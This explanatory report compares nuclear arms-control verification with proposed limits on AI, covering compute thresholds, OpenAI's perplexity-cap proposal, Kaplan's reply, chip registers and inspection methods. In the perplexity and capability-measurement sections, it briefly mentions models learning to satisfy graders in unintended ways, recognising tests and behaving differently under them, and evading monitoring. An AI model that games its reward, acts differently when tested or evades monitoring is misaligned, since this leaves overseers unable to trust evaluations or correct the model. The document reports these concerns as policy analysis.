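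Smaller disputes often ended quietly. When the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers in 1976, its officials admitted the delay and caught up within months. How well such complaints worked seems to have depended on overall relations between the two countries. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a review of American compliance reports from 1984 to 2020, found that Moscow's record improved when relations were good and worsened again after they soured in the 2000s. Those reports give the American view, and Russia had complaints of its own.

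Both governments suspended New START's inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors back in, and in November it put off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes. The United States declared in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to convene the commission. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American officials still thought Russia had probably ended 2022 below the limit of 1,550 warheads.

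President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and he wanted Britain and France in any future talks. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It stopped sending its own data in March and notifications in June.

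Putin complained that the Americans wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while they "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities". His complaint is very close to Coe and Vaynman's argument. The inspection rules had not changed since 2011, but the United States was now helping Ukraine fight Russia and had more use for whatever its inspectors saw. Putin may also have been looking for leverage, as his demand about Ukraine suggests.

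Without inspections and data, the United States could judge only that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. The U.S. State Department said one reason for the doubt was that Russia had been just one warhead below the limit when it last declared its numbers. A single submarine returning from maintenance could have pushed the total over unless crews removed warheads elsewhere. Under the treaty, Russia would have had to report the change.

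Nearly two years after the data stopped, satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large violation but could no longer tell whether there had been a small one. The State Department did not think the possible excess threatened American security, and it conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. A few dozen extra warheads would make no military difference to arsenals of this size, but they could matter politically by giving opponents of a treaty a reason to say that the other side cheats.

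### Monitoring without inspectors

Morić and Korda wrote their proposal shortly before New START expired, assuming that neither Russia nor the United States would soon let the other's inspectors onto its bases. They suggest keeping the treaty's limits, resuming the exchange of data and notifications, and replacing inspectors with "cooperative technical means", which would require each government to help satellites see its weapons. The old rules only required governments not to hide their weapons from satellites.

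The inspecting country would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed. Crews would paint satellite-readable codes on bombers and missile trucks. To check warheads, the host would take the shroud off a chosen missile so that the inspecting country could count the re-entry vehicles by satellite. The inspecting country would also use satellites to watch for crews loading missiles. An older American study estimated that loading an SS-18 into its silo took about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass over more than once every 12 hours, preferably with radar that works at night and through cloud.

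The plan reduces the danger of inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe, because nobody walks around the base and a satellite a few hundred kilometres up can photograph only what the host uncovers. It would also allow more checks each year. Other countries could use their own satellites to observe the weapons too, though Morić and Korda think keeping the viewing times short and secret would limit this.

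Some weapons features would be hard to check by satellite. The best commercial satellite images show details of about 30 cm, and the fins that distinguish a nuclear B-52 from a conventional one are about that long, so each would fill a single pixel. In one commercial image of open submarine tubes, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the five bumps inside were missiles or water seals. Government satellites would do better, but the country being inspected could still put an inflatable dummy in a silo.

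A satellite cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, but a country trying to stay under a limit has no reason to pass off decoys as warheads. Counting every cone on a missile as a warhead gives a safe maximum for that missile. The harder problem, which New START's inspectors also faced, is the missiles nobody chose to look at.

Morić and Korda expect confidence in compliance to approach the level under New START over time if both sides cooperate fully. That may be optimistic, because their plan needs Russia to resume the declarations it stopped in 2023. Without them, there is no declared number to check against a satellite's count of one missile. The two governments have not adopted the plan.

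The plan offers much less for stored and tactical warheads, which American governments most want the next agreement to cover. Radar satellites can detect traffic around a depot and might reveal a large movement of weapons. Sensors on the vehicles that carry warheads could add to this evidence. But neither would show how many warheads were in the depot when monitoring began.

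## What a limit on AI should count

SALT I limited the number of silos and launch tubes because satellites could see them, and the United States and the Soviet Union then put more warheads on each missile. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would also have to count something, and developers could respond by improving whatever it didn't count.

Developers build a large AI model in two main stages. In pretraining, they use thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and developers adjust it further to strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. Each use of the finished model takes additional computation.

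### Five candidates

A government or a group of companies could set a limit at several points in this process.

| What the limit counts | What could grow outside it |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chips designed to fall just below the limit; better use of old ones |
| Data centres | Smaller sites linked together; sites in other countries |
| Computation used to train a model | Better algorithms; more computation when people use the model |
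| Measured capability | Abilities the tests miss; discoveries that companies hold in reserve |
| Particular uses | The same model in every other use |

Limits on chips have already caused displacement. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links. The department restricted those too a year later, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia had no reason to slow the links except the rule, which makes this case clearer than most nuclear ones.

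A limit on training would not cover the computation used to run the model afterwards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word), while running the model takes about two. The computation that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 30 trillion tokens of output. A company that had reached its training cap could use its spare chips to run more copies of the model, or to let each copy reason for longer, which often improves the answers.

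If a limit applied only to released models, a company could keep stronger ones for its own use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores OpenAI published in November include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, the company's latest release. An unreleased model resembles a warhead in storage, except that the company can already use it for research.

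Limits on uses are the least intrusive. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country had to give up a chip or a model. But such a limit is as hard to enforce as a limit on targeting would have been, because a model that summarises reports for an insurance company could also propose targets for an army. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to put general-purpose models into military systems.

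### Computation thresholds in law

Several laws already use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with more duties for the largest companies |
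| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties |
| President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the federal government |

None of these rules forbids anyone to train a larger model. They work more like the notifications under New START than like its ceilings.

Biden's order also covered data centres that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a site would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, so a company could have stayed below the limit by dividing the work between two sites, though it would have run more slowly.

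The European and Californian thresholds cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a company cannot avoid them by moving work from one to the other. Their weakness is that they stay fixed while developers learn to train more capable models with less computation. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the best in the world when they were released. Those models fall below the American thresholds regardless of their capabilities.

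### What would grow under a fixed cap

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the computation needed for a given capability is falling. They put 179 models on one scale by combining their scores on 38 tests, and then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* like this:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because all the models within a family used the same methods and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

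$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Suppose an agreement capped every training run at 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, a run at the cap would be worth 6 × 10²⁶ of today's operations after one year and 36 times the original cap after two:

$$10^{26} \times 6^2 = 3.6 \times 10^{27}$$

A compute threshold would become outdated at the same rate. After about 15 months, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had needed 10²⁶.

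The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range is from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, so the improvement over two years could be anywhere from none to a factor of 2,500. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

Even with the central estimate, the cap on computation would cut the pace of improvement by almost half. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, and algorithms alone would still add about 0.3. The 36-fold gain over two years equals about 0.6 units, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Without a cap, the same gain would take about 13 months.

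The cap might slow progress less than that now. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The cap would also let companies run as many small experiments as they like to find better methods. But some improvements may be hard to find without very large training runs, in which case the cap would slow algorithmic progress too.

### How algorithms differ from extra warheads

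A cap on computation does not limit efficiency, much as SALT I did not limit the number of warheads per launcher, but the comparison fails in several ways.

A missile can carry only a limited weight, and even SALT II's generous rules allowed no more than 14 warheads on one. Nobody knows the corresponding limit on how much algorithms can improve. A factory had to build each extra warhead, and a crew had to install it. A better training method takes almost no extra work to reuse, and it can reach a rival through a publication, a departing employee or a theft.

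Adding computation also has different consequences from adding warheads. Ten warheads can hit ten targets, but in Ho and colleagues' equation, a tenfold increase in effective computation adds 0.39 units of capability, however large the model already is. The 36-fold figure is therefore less alarming than a 36-fold increase in warheads would be. But a small gain in capability can matter a great deal if it lets a model do something dangerous for the first time.

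The superpowers eventually dealt with missiles that carried several warheads by counting the warheads. The equivalent for AI would be to limit what a model can do instead of what goes into training it.

### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a limit of this kind on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over *N* tokens is:

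$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, where *L* is the loss. A lower score means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

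Pachocki wanted companies to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they could understand and monitor their models better. He expected models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

That could happen soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI admits that its test used little data.

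Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as a reason both to build AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. Altman and Brockman proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improved, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, dismisses it as a fancy way of setting no limits.

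### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it ignores reinforcement learning, companies can change the score by changing how they train or test, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

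| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same effect was smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. The loss of its models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. If OpenAI had accepted a cap at GPT-4's level in 2023, it could still have made most of that progress. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement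 learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

The companies made that change without any cap. If they adopted one now and reinforcement learning then grew, that would not prove the cap caused the growth. Similarly, the appearance of Soviet multiple-warhead missiles after SALT I does not prove that the treaty caused the Soviets to deploy them.

Kaplan thinks such a shift could be "a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to satisfy the grader in ways its developers did not intend. Stability theorists could welcome the movement of missiles from silos to submarines, but Kaplan fears that AI development would move towards the less safe method.

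The unit is also open to dispute. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, so only the second appears to have crossed a line at 0.70. A limit on loss per token would therefore favour OpenAI, much as Reagan's 1982 proposal on land-based missiles favoured the United States. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this bias.

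A company could also make a strong model look weak. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also expect companies to keep discovering better methods that the cap stops them from using. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump. They call this unused progress an "overhang", and it is the closest AI equivalent to warheads that a country could put back on its missiles.

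Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap. They argue that the delay is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and that companies could amend a flawed standard after adopting it. They would prefer to limit algorithmic progress in pretraining as well. That would close the largest gap, but it would restrict what researchers may try. No nuclear treaty did that, and even the ABM Treaty left both countries free to do research.

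Kaplan wants to measure general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly plans to track how much of the work of building new models AI is doing. These are closer to the danger than perplexity is, but they are also harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. If models behave differently under test, measured capability could be as misleading as START I's count of bomber weapons.

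The figures support using more than one unit, as New START did. A limit on all the computation that goes into a model, including reinforcement learning, would count the work that perplexity doesn't measure, and a capability test would detect some of the gains in efficiency.

### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Some critics think AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the treaties to be a useful guide. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory and defend the comparison, summarise three differences that Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison identified in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital and does not need the same physical infrastructure. It also changes much faster, so the systems a treaty covers may be obsolete by the time negotiators finish it.

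The role of companies matters partly because AI earns money. A missile in a silo earns nothing, and a government that scraps it saves on maintenance. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off slowing down together but each gains by continuing.

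A deal like this becomes more fragile as more participants join. If each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 90 per cent with two participants, 74 per cent with six and 36 per cent with twenty. President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord in September 2026, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight.

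A trained model is also easier to copy than a warhead. It is a file, and anyone who obtains it can make more copies without repeating the training, whereas a country that stole a warhead design would still need plutonium or enriched uranium to build one. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no agreement can recall it.

AI also has no agreed unit of danger, whereas people know roughly what a warhead does. Pachocki, who proposed perplexity as a yardstick, wrote that he did not know which abilities would appear at the loss that worried him.

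Fujimoto and Benz accept that no historical analogy is exact. They keep the nuclear one because they think the stakes are comparable, because the nuclear record is the longest case of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could verify, and because people who work on AI already know the basic ideas of deterrence. Only the second reason does much to answer the objections, since two technologies can be equally dangerous and still need different rules.

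The record weakens some of the objections. The nuclear treaties also relied on crude units, counting a 100-kiloton warhead the same as one several times as powerful. Technology also moved faster than nuclear negotiators did, and missiles with multiple warheads arrived before SALT I. And training the largest models still takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects that a government can count.

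The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. START I took nine years to negotiate. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold every year for that long, it would fall by a factor of ten million. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, but an AI agreement with a fixed numerical limit would need frequent revision. START II took less than a year to negotiate, so quick negotiations are possible when both sides want them.

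The commercial objection may be the strongest. The closest precedent is the attempt to limit air forces between the world wars, which failed, and civilian and military AI are at least as hard to separate as civilian and military aircraft production were.

Fujimoto and Benz themselves say it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring cuts. OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken such a step by publishing their loss curves, even though this helps each company judge how far ahead the other is.

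## How an AI agreement could be checked

A government that accepted a binding limit on AI would want better evidence of its rivals' compliance than the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked how far experience with verifying nuclear arms control could help.

Mauricio Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI. He compared three kinds of agreement: the American–Soviet limits on weapons, the bans on nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty and related agreements. Under the last group, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For each kind, he examined how the checks worked, what they missed and why governments resisted them. He then asked whether governments would resist checks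 on AI more strongly. He considered only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, because algorithms and data are harder to track.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Data centres resemble civilian nuclear plants. Both have legitimate uses and hold secrets, and many belong to companies. Inspectors could start from a list of declared chips at a data centre, as they could from a list of declared nuclear material at a plant.

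Baker also found differences between checking nuclear weapons and checking AI. Governments negotiated nuclear checks after seeing what the weapons did, whereas some of the dangers of AI are still speculative. Enriching uranium scatters particles that an inspector can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, and AI has no obvious equivalent. AI inspectors might also have to check how someone used a computer, which nuclear inspectors never had to do. Checking AI is easier in one way, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, while uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places.

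The strongest verification system in each family of nuclear agreements has no known major failure, but this record offers limited reassurance because few governments have tried to cheat these systems. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapon while under the IAEA's strictest rules. He tentatively counts the 9M729 missile as a success for American monitoring, although six years passed between the first tests and Washington's public accusation.

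The weaker inspection systems failed. The IAEA originally concentrated on the sites each country declared, and it missed secret sites that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. Iraq did some of its work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome, if governments made two preparations, which he called "tall orders". They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend quickly when the politics allowed.

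### Matching the methods

Later researchers have worked mostly on the first preparation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances, though some would need large investments. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and found that those a treaty most needs are the least mature.

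The table pairs the main nuclear methods with their nearest AI equivalents.

| Nuclear method | AI equivalent | What it would show | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Satellites and electricity records | Where the largest data centres are | Many small sites; what any site is computing | Researchers use both; no AI treaty does |
| Declared lists of weapons | A register of chips | Who holds which chips, and where | Chips that nobody declared | Proposed; partial private counts exist |
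| Monitors at missile plants | Monitors at chip factories | How many new chips there are and where they go | Chips made earlier, or outside the agreement | Proposed; tested on missiles, not chips |
| Visits to bases | Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | What the chips do between visits | Available now |
| Warhead confirmation | Repeating part of a training run on a trusted computer | Whether declared work was what the developer said | Work that nobody declared | Needs more research |

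### Finding data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: finding hidden chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that supervised chips are used within the rules. They think the search for hidden chips will fail first.

Large data centres are easy to find. The research group Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate data centres holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for the biggest. In another test, a program recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts but did much worse on smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

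A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Even at the upper figure, visiting each one twice a year would take 2,650 inspections, fewer than the roughly 2,900 that Baker reports the IAEA makes. The number of data centres has grown since, so this is only a rough guide to the effort needed.

Electricity records can support the satellite images, but a site running climate simulations also draws a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

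The search gets harder as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 2,800 in two years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than researchers using public information can, but warn that nobody can completely rule out a large site hidden by a government.

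Inspectors who cannot find undeclared sites check only what a government chooses to show them, a problem the IAEA has also faced. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven would send inspectors into data centres, but the eight as a group pay less attention to finding hidden data centres.

### Counting chips and watching factories

A register would give each advanced chip a serial number and record its owner and location. Inspectors could then pick numbers at random and ask to see those chips, much as New START inspectors chose one missile from a declared list.

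Baker calculated how many chips they would have to check for a 90 per cent chance of catching a serious violation. He assumed a world with 2.5 billion suitable chips and a violation involving 10,000 of them, and got about 580,000 checks a year. With today's 20.2 million chips, the same formula gives a much smaller number:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.9)}{\ln(1 - 10{,}000/20{,}200{,}000)} \approx 4{,}650$$

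Sampling can show that declared chips are missing or altered, but it can't detect chips that were never declared. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a coded question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away:

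$$\text{distance} \le \frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.01 \text{ s}}{2} = 1{,}500 \text{ km}$$

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel, which means export officials do not yet use it but could build it with existing technology. The method shows where a chip is but not what the chip is doing.

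New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Baker suggested putting instruments on the chip-making machines, checking what the factories buy, and posting monitors at the factory gates, as the superpowers did at Votkinsk and Magna. If every new chip were added to the register, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly when the agreement began.

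Chip-making may not stay concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own industry, and it might see American or Taiwanese control of the register as a threat.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors in a data centre can count chips, but they can't see whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The developer will not want to hand over the model, which may be worth billions of dollars and have military uses. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they have to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design.

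Yonadav Shavit, a researcher whose work appeared alongside Baker's in 2023, proposed a solution that Ansari describes. It would work roughly like this:

1. During training, the chips save copies of the model at intervals and compute a short digital fingerprint of each copy.
2. The inspectors receive the fingerprints, which do not reveal the model.
3. They choose part of the training run to examine.
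4. A computer that both sides trust repeats that part, using the developer's data, and checks whether the result matches.

The developer has to commit to an answer before learning which part the inspectors will check, as in a New START inspection. Both governments have to trust the same computer, which is also a weakness of warhead confirmation. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a whole data centre that both sides have checked, and special monitoring equipment at the sites under inspection. Ansari says methods of this kind still need research, and Shavit himself left the design of a provably secure version to future work.

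Another idea is to put a meter inside each chip to count its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, or five and a half to eight years in all.

He argues that such devices do not have to be unbreakable. The IAEA seals containers of nuclear material, and a determined government could break a seal, but the inspectors would probably notice. A chip that showed signs of tampering would serve the same purpose.

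Baker's later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), sets out six overlapping layers of checks. Some are in the chips, some are in equipment around them, such as taps on network cables, and some depend on people, including whistle-blowers. Until such methods are ready, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify. This would work today, but it would be expensive for the chips' owners.

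### Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are much more pessimistic about AI. They build on Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can reveal too much. Almost every weapon has some civilian relative, they note, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments limit some technologies and not others. They think two features matter:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, inspectors need to look more closely.
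- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who look closely will learn about many other things.

They sorted 24 technologies into four groups. Some changed groups over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970; early satellites. Best prospects (2 cases) | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles. Agreements with few or restricted inspections (16 cases) |
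| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons; long-range missiles before 1970. Agreements possible with close inspection (6 cases) | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, drones. The "dead zone" (5 cases) |

A technology can become easier to monitor, as long-range missiles did. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos while the space rockets stood on large, well-known launch pads, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman had credited satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart.

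Peaceful and military space technology became harder to tell apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal too much about other American satellites. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

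Civilian and military nuclear programmes are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear programmes are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not fear for the country's other defences, and West Germany accepted inspections.

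Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military system may look like a civilian one until someone examines its code, and armed forces and companies will use AI in so many ways that no government will want to allow such an examination. They suggest rules about behaviour, which others can judge by its effects, but a government would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

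Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them but left out components such as microprocessors, so their classification of AI is a forecast from other cases. It also assumes an agreement that bans military uses and permits civilian ones. Under a cap on all large training runs, inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. In their scheme, large data centres might then belong with warships, which are conspicuous but have many uses, and for which governments have accepted limited inspections. But the cap would also restrict valuable civilian work, and governments usually try to avoid such restrictions.

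### Whether there is anything physical to measure

Fujimoto and Benz raised a different objection in June 2026. Nuclear inspectors relied on measurements that any trained expert could repeat. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. No equivalent instrument can show in advance whether an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

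The best reply is that AI runs on physical equipment. Chips have serial numbers, data centres use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can estimate how much computation took place. Fujimoto and Benz themselves accept much of this, calling computation a "quantifiable and verifiable metric". But they suggest limiting it only in military AI, so inspectors would again have to tell military chips from civilian ones.

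The reply works for a limit on computation but not for a limit on what a model can do, because two models trained with the same computation may have very different abilities. Nuclear inspectors had a narrower job, because they counted warheads and never had to predict how a government would use them. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, an American research institute that favours halting AI development, treats certifying tests of a model as a separate task from locating chips and checking their use.

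An agreement restricting research into better algorithms would be even harder to check, since it would concern what people study. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such an agreement, but warns that research on verification could also help people evade it.

Fujimoto and Benz think the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be the closest warning for an AI agreement. Companies as well as governments work with biotechnology, the expertise has spread around the world, and most uses are peaceful. More than fifty years later, the convention still has no formal system for checking compliance.

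### What would have to come first

Nuclear verification took decades to build. The United States and Russia took 39 years to go from monitoring by satellite alone, under SALT I, to counting the warheads on selected missiles, under New START. The IAEA first inspected research reactors and later all of a country's declared nuclear facilities. It gained stronger powers to look for secret facilities in 1997, after it had missed Iraq's secret programme.

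An AI agreement could introduce its checks in stages. Governments that wanted only to exchange information about large data centres could begin with satellites, declarations and visits. A cap on training would also need a definition of which chips count, a register of them, monitoring at the factories, and a way to check what the chips compute. The register and the factory monitoring are the most urgent, because inspectors may later have to find every chip sold before they are in place. The check on computation is the furthest from being ready.

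Governments could build some of the systems for checking an AI agreement before they agree on any limit. They have spent more than two decades building a network of 300 stations to detect nuclear explosions, although the 1996 test ban treaty it serves has never taken effect. The network has detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

An early version of AI verification might come from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the United States could use checks on the chips it sells abroad to try out methods for a later agreement. This fits Baker's advice to start with a limited system. But those checks would enforce American rules on foreign buyers, while a treaty between rivals would also require the United States to let others inspect its own data centres.
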